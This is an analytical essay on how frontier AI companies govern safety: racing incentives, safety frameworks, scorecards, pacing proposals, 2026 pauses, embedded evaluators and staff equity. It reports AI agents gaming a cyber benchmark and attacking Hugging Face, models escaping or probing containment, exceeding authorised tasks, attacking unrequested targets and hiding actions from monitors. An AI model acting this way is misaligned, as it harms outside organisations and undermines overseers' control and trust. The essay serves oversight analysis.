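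The first promise lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the racing model, the leader cuts safety the most when its lead is small, so the promise expires when the danger is greatest. Anthropic could reply that a company that has almost lost its lead can't protect anyone by stopping. Whether that's true depends on how the competitor behaves. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is still significant, and it would lose money by waiting.

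Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, plays down the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So Anthropic gave up a promise it was already free to withdraw. But under the old policy it would have had to withdraw the promise publicly when it wanted to go ahead with a dangerous model, whereas under the new one it can go ahead without breaking a promise.

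In exchange, Anthropic has promised more disclosure. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Since April 2026, the trustees who elect most of its board have also been able to request such a review, and they must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group METR examined one of the reports and questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

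Anthropic also sets itself public, non-binding goals. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished in October 2026. So the company does pursue some goals that it could have abandoned, though this one also improved its product and did not require it to withhold anything.

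### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its own framework stating that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

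The argument behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. This is often true of information that any model could provide. The argument is less convincing for a model that has a new capability or might act against its users, because a second dangerous model adds to the risk of harm.

OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the competitor is important because, without it, two companies with such clauses could each cite the other's latest cut in precautions as a reason for a further one. This is how the teams in the racing model end up with so few precautions. The condition would still let OpenAI lower its precautions nearly to a careless competitor's level, but it would have to stop before reaching that level.

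Google DeepMind's safety framework uses what the company calls critical capability levels. The second version, in February 2025, strengthened the security recommendations and began to address deceptive AI. The third, that September, added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale and expanded the treatment of models that might resist human control. But Google has described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them, and has said that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

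All three companies can therefore relax at least some safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's provision is the narrowest because a competitor must first have released a dangerous system. Anthropic can proceed if it no longer has a large lead over a competitor that might do so.

### Scoring the companies' promises

Several groups have tried to measure whether AI companies keep their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt. It scored 16 companies, using only what they had disclosed, on eight commitments made to the White House from July 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

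University researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95. The researchers had rewritten many of the questions, so greater secrecy isn't the only reason for the fall.

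The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts gave eight companies letter grades based on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and current harms.

| Company | Transparency Index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index (overall grade) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
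| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| xAI | 14 | D |

No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people. The low grades partly reflect an unsolved scientific problem, so even a company with excellent intentions might not score much higher.

The scores mostly measure what companies publish. A company that scored zero on protecting its weights may have good security but keep quiet about it, since details would help thieves. Another might publish a long policy and ignore it. The scores also depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments but answered only about a third of the transparency questions.

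These scorecards cannot measure whether a company would give up a large amount of money for safety, because such choices are rare and usually made in private. They are better at identifying companies that skip the easy steps. xAI and Meta could improve their scores considerably by publishing more documents, which would not oblige them to delay any model.

### Slowing down together

If companies won't slow down alone, they could agree to do it at the same time. In the example above, A and B would both gain from a binding agreement that let A finish safely. In June 2026, Anthropic's institute raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

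Dario Amodei took this further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two main reasons, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The first was that companies were using AI to develop the next generation of models faster than safety research could keep up. The second was that in July OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of AI agents, which attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test.

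Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with the same kind of access as employees. They would then coordinate safety standards within democratic countries, and eventually governments would reach global agreements. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

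A company that endorses a joint slowdown doesn't have to slow down until the others agree to the details. Embedded evaluators could help companies reach an agreement, because a company is more likely to hold back if someone it trusts can confirm that its competitors are doing the same. In the racing model, companies take more risks when they learn how capable their rivals are, so evaluators should report on safety without revealing who is ahead.

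They also need to be independent. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture earns $200 million a year from a client it may have to criticise.

### Antitrust law

Amodei also asked the US government for an antitrust waiver. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train a larger model for six months, a court could treat them like two carmakers that agree to delay a better engine. A separate law gives some protection to joint research, but lawyers at Holland & Knight think it only partly covers agreements to slow AI development. They also warn of private lawsuits and of claims that directors breached their duties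 by agreeing to slow down.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel, since established companies can afford to comply with heavy rules and start-ups can't. This concern is serious for rules that apply to everyone, but weaker for rules limited to the most advanced models, which already cost far more to train than a typical start-up can raise. A waiver would also be harder to abuse if it let companies discuss training schedules and safety tests, but not prices or customers.

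Antitrust law explains only some of what companies have failed to do. Any company can legally slow down, admit outside evaluators or publish its test results on its own. The law hinders agreements to slow down together, which a company needs if it is racing only because the others are.

### What has happened since September

The White House accord of 29 September does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

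Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic will also try a rule against using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones for the first 14 days, with an exception for safety research, according to The Geek, a Russian technology site. Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares were up 8% when HuffPost Greece covered the announcement, although other news may have helped.

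In the same essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators would have the power to block training, internal use or commercial release. The law would also require independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve AI, and control the overall pace of AI development. It would bind companies that never volunteered, and they would not need an antitrust waiver to obey it.

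Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is generally six to 12 months. If every American company had delayed by six weeks, as Anthropic did, the country would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

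## Who can stop a model, and when they have done so

A safety framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs, but people still have to judge whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need them and whether its safeguards work. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nearly all of these people work for the chief executive.

### From test results to a release

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
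|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Staff and outside testers (advisory) | Staff and outside testers (advisory) | Staff and outside testers (advisory) |
| Recommend safeguards | Safety Advisory Group (advisory) | Safety staff and outside reviewers (advisory) | Safety staff (advisory) |
| Decide | Sam Altman and other leaders (binding) | Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (binding) | Councils of executives (binding) |
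| Overrule the decision | Safety and Security Committee (binding) | The board, and in special cases the trust (binding) | Sundar Pichai or Alphabet's board (binding) |

Outside testers and reviewers don't report to the chief executive, although they depend on the company for access. Everyone else in the first three rows is the chief executive or works for him.

OpenAI begins with quick tests, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. These tests measure stand-ins for a danger because testing the real thing, such as whether a model would help someone attack a real power grid, would be unsafe. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove the model has it. OpenAI then considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert testing, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

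Companies have a lot of room for interpretation when they decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. This was a precaution, according to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. Both companies may have been right, but each was interpreting ambiguous results about a model it wanted to sell.

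OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the group consists of OpenAI staff and that the April 2025 version of the framework did not name them. Under the first version, the chief executive appointed members to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Terms like these would let him quietly replace an adviser who kept recommending delays.

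The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is the real check, because it can halt a release and does not report to Altman. The board could already reverse management's release decisions under the 2023 framework, according to The Edge Singapore. The committee gained authority to delay launches when it became independent in September 2024, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. By then it had reviewed the safety tests of OpenAI's o1 model, according to the company's *Update on safety and security practices*. Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever stopped a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 because its proceedings are confidential.

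At Anthropic, Amodei shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over that post in 2024. In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report violations to the officer anonymously. Kaplan's standing makes him hard to ignore, but he helps run the research he may have to stop.

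According to GovAI, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to proceed that the company bases partly on marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. Suppose a new Claude model could help criminals break into banks, but a competitor already sells one that can. Amodei cannot approve the release by himself if Anthropic argues that it would therefore change little, but he doesn't need the trustees' approval if he argues that Claude's safeguards make it safe regardless of competitors. Managers who want to avoid a vote have a reason to prefer the second argument.

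Anthropic says it has also had to brief the trustees regularly since April 2026. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. The trust appointed both to the board, so they depend less on Amodei than his executives do. The policy is still Anthropic's "voluntary framework", which the company can amend.

Google DeepMind's process is the hardest to follow. Under its 2025 framework, when a model comes close to a dangerous capability, the company writes a response plan and submits it to internal councils for approval. Executives such as co-founder Shane Legg and DeepMind's chief operating officer have led these councils. A team separate from the developers runs some of the tests and keeps the questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass them. But Google publishes little about what reaches Alphabet's board. In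 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the model's safety card, so early users could not see what the reviewers had found.

### The decisions of 2026

| Decision | Trigger | Who decided | How long it lasted | Known cost | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The model's skill at finding software flaws | Management | At least two months | Lost sales, amount not public | METR tested the model, not the decision |
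| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Management | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Not public | METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, not the pause |
| Anthropic halts external cyber tests and some training (August) | Claude models broke into outside organisations | Management | Several weeks for the training | Not public | METR is investigating the incidents |
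| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | Safety and security concerns | Management | Not public | Not public | None known |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber features (September) | The company's first "Critical" cyber rating | Management | No end date announced | Some cybersecurity sales | British government tests supported the concern |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model reached the internet | Management | 11 days | Not public | None of the pause itself |
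| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model exceeded its authorised tasks in tests | Management | OpenAI dropped the planned October release | Possibly slower revenue growth | None known |
| Anthropic postpones its next training run (November) | Concern about the pace of AI development | Management | About six weeks | Not public | None yet |

A stop is attributed to "management" here if the company announced it as its own decision or press reports attributed it to the company. A board committee may have privately pressed for some of these stops, and managers might stop a model because they expect the committee to do so if they don't. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trustees or any company's full board ordered a stop.

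Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but offered it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. METR tested an early version and estimated that it could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This is one of the better examples of restraint, because Anthropic gave up sales before the model had caused any known harm. But Anthropic already had more demand than it could serve, so the restriction probably cost it less revenue than it would have cost a company with spare computing capacity.

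OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August slowdown to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI paused part of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

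OpenAI's written rules probably mattered here. They require safeguards before release for models below the Critical level, and also during development for models that reach it, whether or not a release is planned. Once OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that level for Astra, these rules gave it a reason to restrict the work. But OpenAI also decided when the new safeguards were good enough. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and began releasing the model two days later.

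The released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities. Later tests by Britain's AI Security Institute supported that limit. In 29.2% of simulated runs, an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off attacked targets that it had not been asked to attack, according to The Next Web.

### How OpenAI's September pause ended

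OpenAI stopped the most types of activity after a smaller incident. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then suspended other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, so more than one event may have contributed.

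OpenAI ended its training pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, about three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

*Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI used the pause to rebuild the closed environments where it trains and tests models. The company then had its strongest models try to escape from these environments. They found several new ways out, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI also says it found no route to the internet that a model could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This cautious claim leaves open whether a model could do so with more effort.

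Outside reviewers had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published the results on 22 October. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs. The public has to trust OpenAI on whether its systems were ready when training resumed.

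A company of OpenAI's size can afford an 11-day pause. Suppose OpenAI's computing costs $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. If every chip had been idle, the pause would have wasted $1.1 billion, less than 1% of the more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. The actual waste would have been smaller, because customers kept using ChatGPT and OpenAI needed some chips for the escape tests. The cost of delaying later models is harder to estimate.

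Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters, and OpenAI dropped its planned October release. Losing that release may have contributed to OpenAI's weak revenue growth that autumn, although the slow start of a later model, GPT-6.2, explains part of it. Still, OpenAI gave up the model when it needed growth to pay for its compute commitments.

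### Anthropic and Meta

In August, after Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the kinds of training it considered riskier. Anthropic announced these steps itself on 31 August. METR was investigating the incidents by October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but that investigation would not necessarily establish how much training Anthropic had paused.

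Even less is known about Meta's delay of a Muse model, which Mark Zuckerberg mentioned in September while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down together. The example supported his case by suggesting that companies could be trusted to act on their own. Outsiders don't know how long the delay lasted or what problem caused it, so they can't tell whether Meta held the model back because it was dangerous or simply finished it late.

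Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run from November to January is different because no particular incident prompted it. It also came after the company's stock-market listing. But the six-week delay is short, and outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

### Why the companies stopped

If the people in charge act on their own judgement of the danger, we would expect them to sometimes stop a model before anyone outside has noticed a problem. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 anyway, few people would have known about its poor test results, at least until it misbehaved in a customer's systems. These cases are the best evidence that judgement about safety can delay a product.

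Fear of legal trouble fits the August stops better. Models had broken into other organisations' computers, and continuing as before would have looked reckless in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Fear of legal trouble explains the September pause less well if only the harm counts, because OpenAI stopped more of its work then than after the Hugging Face attack, which was more serious. However, a senator had opened an investigation in the meantime, so another escape would have been harder to excuse.

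Anthropic was preparing to list its shares during the summer, and OpenAI was seeking money from private investors in September. Both had reasons to look responsible, but they also had reasons to show growth, and withholding a product works against that. An approaching sale of shares therefore does not clearly favour a delay. Such a sale cannot explain Meta's decision, and Anthropic postponed its training run 11 days after its shares had begun trading. Reputation may still have mattered in all these cases.

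Some decisions to stop a model also made engineering sense. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide, and a company learns little from a test that its models can cheat on. A business that asks an AI agent to update one database also does not want it to change three others. OpenAI could therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 for commercial reasons alone. The decision is no less useful for safety, but it gives less reason to expect the same restraint when a dangerous model works well for customers.

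Read cautiously, the cases suggest that companies will stop for days or weeks when they have found a specific problem they think they can fix. They don't show whether a company would give up a profitable model for a year, or stop because of a danger it didn't know how to fix. In a year with fewer incidents, managers might also find it harder to justify a pause to colleagues who want to continue.

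None of these cases involves Google, although the company restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, according to 9to5Google. Google's absence could mean that its models caused fewer problems, that its managers were more willing to accept the risks, or that it stopped models privately. Outsiders can't tell which without information from inside the company.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

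Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide that view. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A finished model may also notice that someone is testing it and behave better than usual. And some risks depend on the company's own habits, such as whether it monitors the models its staff use.

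In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Altman promised the same. Their companies have since offered quite different terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The overall risk from Anthropic's models | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Its conclusions, with limited redactions and no company veto |
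| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Selected models and records, and approved staff | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Records and versions of the model from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behaviour | A few models and selected test records | Findings about released models only |
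| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined in detail | Some of its findings |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to the original promise. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The evaluators cannot normally see customer data, legally protected conversations or the design of the models, which Anthropic fears could leak because METR also works with competitors.

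The publication terms are also strong, because Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks the company has removed too much, METR can say so publicly without revealing the missing information. A company could still hide an embarrassing detail by claiming it belonged to one of the categories, but it would risk a public complaint from its evaluator.

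Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which other evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

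Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. The American Conservative appears to have misreported this investment as Accenture's fee. The actual fee is unclear, and the earlier estimate of $200 million a year may be far too high. Accenture would have a conflict of interest even with a smaller fee, because an unfavourable report could harm the rest of its business with Anthropic.

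### What OpenAI's evaluators can see

OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for outside assessors, published in September, already included time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI's managers ignored a warning.

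Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI approves the employees they can speak to. If someone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

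Apollo's publication terms make these limits more important. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The evidence requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but an evaluator who can't read internal messages may struggle to meet it.

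METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR thinks evaluators should ideally have much the same access to a company's code and computing systems as an employee studying the same questions.

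Goodfire will act much like a consultant, studying the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers and publishing some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps debug a model is poorly placed to judge it independently.

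In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more information, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

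Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. It says it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. A gradual start is reasonable for a company that has to protect its models from theft, but Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI's limits are at least partly a choice.

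OpenAI also fired three employees in October. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

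### From evidence to a decision

More time inside a company would help. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed important details or got things wrong. Four months at OpenAI is a large improvement, though even six experienced people cannot review everything that a company's AI agents do.

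None of the announced arrangements lets an evaluator stop a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies don't consider the findings when making decisions. At Anthropic, an alarming report from METR could influence the trustees, who choose most of the board, and would also reach customers and investors. But Amodei could still release the model unless the board intervened.

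Transluce has a more direct route at OpenAI. Its complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so the committee will see evidence that Altman's executives have not edited. Transluce can also bring the committee any disputes over access. It cannot publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if one of those models turns out to be dangerous, the committee may be the only body outside management that knows.

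## Staff: pay, safety teams and freedom to speak

Employees are at an AI company every day, so they often learn about a problem before outside evaluators, who spend a few weeks or months there. An employee can argue against a release, resign over it or warn people outside the company, and how much she stands to lose by doing any of these depends largely on how the company pays her.

### How equity pay works

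AI companies pay their staff partly in stock, which they hand over gradually to give people a reason to stay. An employee receives a grant, which promises her a number of shares. The shares vest, or become hers to keep, usually over four years. If she leaves early, she keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

Early employees of a start-up often receive options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Holders of Anthropic's outstanding options can buy shares at an average price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK. At the $83 offer price, someone with 100,000 options at that average would make about $8 million before tax. Later employees tend to receive restricted stock units, which turn into shares without any payment. Most of Anthropic's units require four years of service and depended on the company going public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In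 Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's stock options were worth $98.2 billion after subtracting what the holders would have to pay for the shares. Holders could already exercise about $50 billion worth, but they had to stay at the company to get most of the other $48 billion.

### What it costs to object

Suppose a researcher at a listed AI company has a grant of 40,000 stock units, the stock trades at $100, and she is two and a half years into a four-year vesting period. She owns 25,000 shares, worth $2.5 million, and expects another 15,000, worth $1.5 million.

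If she resigns in protest at a release, she gives up the $1.5 million. If she instead stays and persuades the company to delay the model, and the share price falls by 10%, her grant loses $400,000 of its value. She therefore loses much less money by winning the argument than by resigning. But if she thinks her manager might dismiss her for arguing, she has to treat the whole $1.5 million as at risk.

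Her stock also gives her a reason to fear disasters. If the model caused one that halved the share price, she would lose $2 million. Considering only her own money, she should prefer the delay if it prevents a disaster that is more than 20% likely. Everyone else would want a delay even if the disaster were much less likely, because most of the possible victims own no stock in the company.

When an employee leaves an AI company, a competitor that hires her may replace the stock she gives up, but a university or a government testing institute can't. Equity pay therefore makes it cheaper for her to move to another AI company than to become an outside critic.

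### Selling stock before a listing

Shares in a private company have no open market, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell, in which the company or its investors buy stock from staff at a set price. The company decides when this happens, who can take part and how much each person can sell.

| Sale | Total | Company valuation | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Not stated |
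| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | 20% of a person's shares, up to $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million a person |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.7 billion | Not stated ($25.91 a share) | Not stated |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Not stated |

Walter (2026) gives the OpenAI totals in *OpenAI-Aktie* and adds that the company bought the stock itself in August instead of bringing in investors. The terms of Anthropic's 2025 buyback are from The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Former employees could also sell in several of these offers. Staff of the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by mid-June 2026, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*.

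More than 600 people sold stock in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about a third of the money, and the others averaged around $8 million.

OpenAI had a good reason to let its staff sell some of their stock, because people who can do so are easier to keep. In 2025 Meta was trying to hire researchers from OpenAI and other labs with pay packages of $100 million or more, as the Greek site Reporter.gr recounts. Most employees never get such an offer, but the few researchers who do gain a lot of influence, since a company that fears losing them has to listen to their objections.

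Tender offers may make staff more independent, because somebody with $8 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle. But selling early can be expensive. An employee who sold 20,000 Anthropic shares in April 2026 received about $518,000. Seven months later, the same shares would have brought $1.66 million at the offer price.

Tender offers also tend to leave out the newest staff. Anthropic's 2025 buyback and OpenAI's October 2025 sale both had two-year requirements. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four-fifths of its staff had by then worked there for less than two years. These newer staff may hold equity worth a lot on paper, and they have the most to lose by leaving.

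### Selling stock after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing was expected to create thousands of paper millionaires, including administrative staff, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). After a listing, insiders are usually bound by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a fixed period. Anthropic's lock-up is staggered, so eligible employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results in early 2027.

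According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the first 10% allowed staff, former staff and other non-founder insiders to sell up to 316 million shares that day. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $26 billion, more than all the sales in the table combined. Holders didn't have to sell, but Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributed the next morning's fall in the share price partly to fears that they would. The founders must keep most of their stock for up to a year.

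Once the two early windows have closed, most Anthropic employees will have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, thinks the rule will let executives talk to staff more openly about sensitive matters, because nobody can trade on the news. That would help people who want to raise a safety concern, but an employee also couldn't quickly sell her stock to end a conflict of interest.

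### The Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led Superalignment, OpenAI's best-known safety team, from July 2023. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do this research about as well as a human, then give it vast amounts of computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", spread over four years.

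Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the last year, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The promise was also for a fixed amount, which became a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing capacity in 2023 is a fair guide to what it had secured, the team's 20% came to about 2% of the capacity it had in 2025.

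OpenAI could therefore have easily kept its promise by waiting, but the team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problem had been there from the start.

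Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to do more safety work as its models improved. They wanted that work to focus on testing models under development, with less theory about future ones.

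### Spreading safety work across the company

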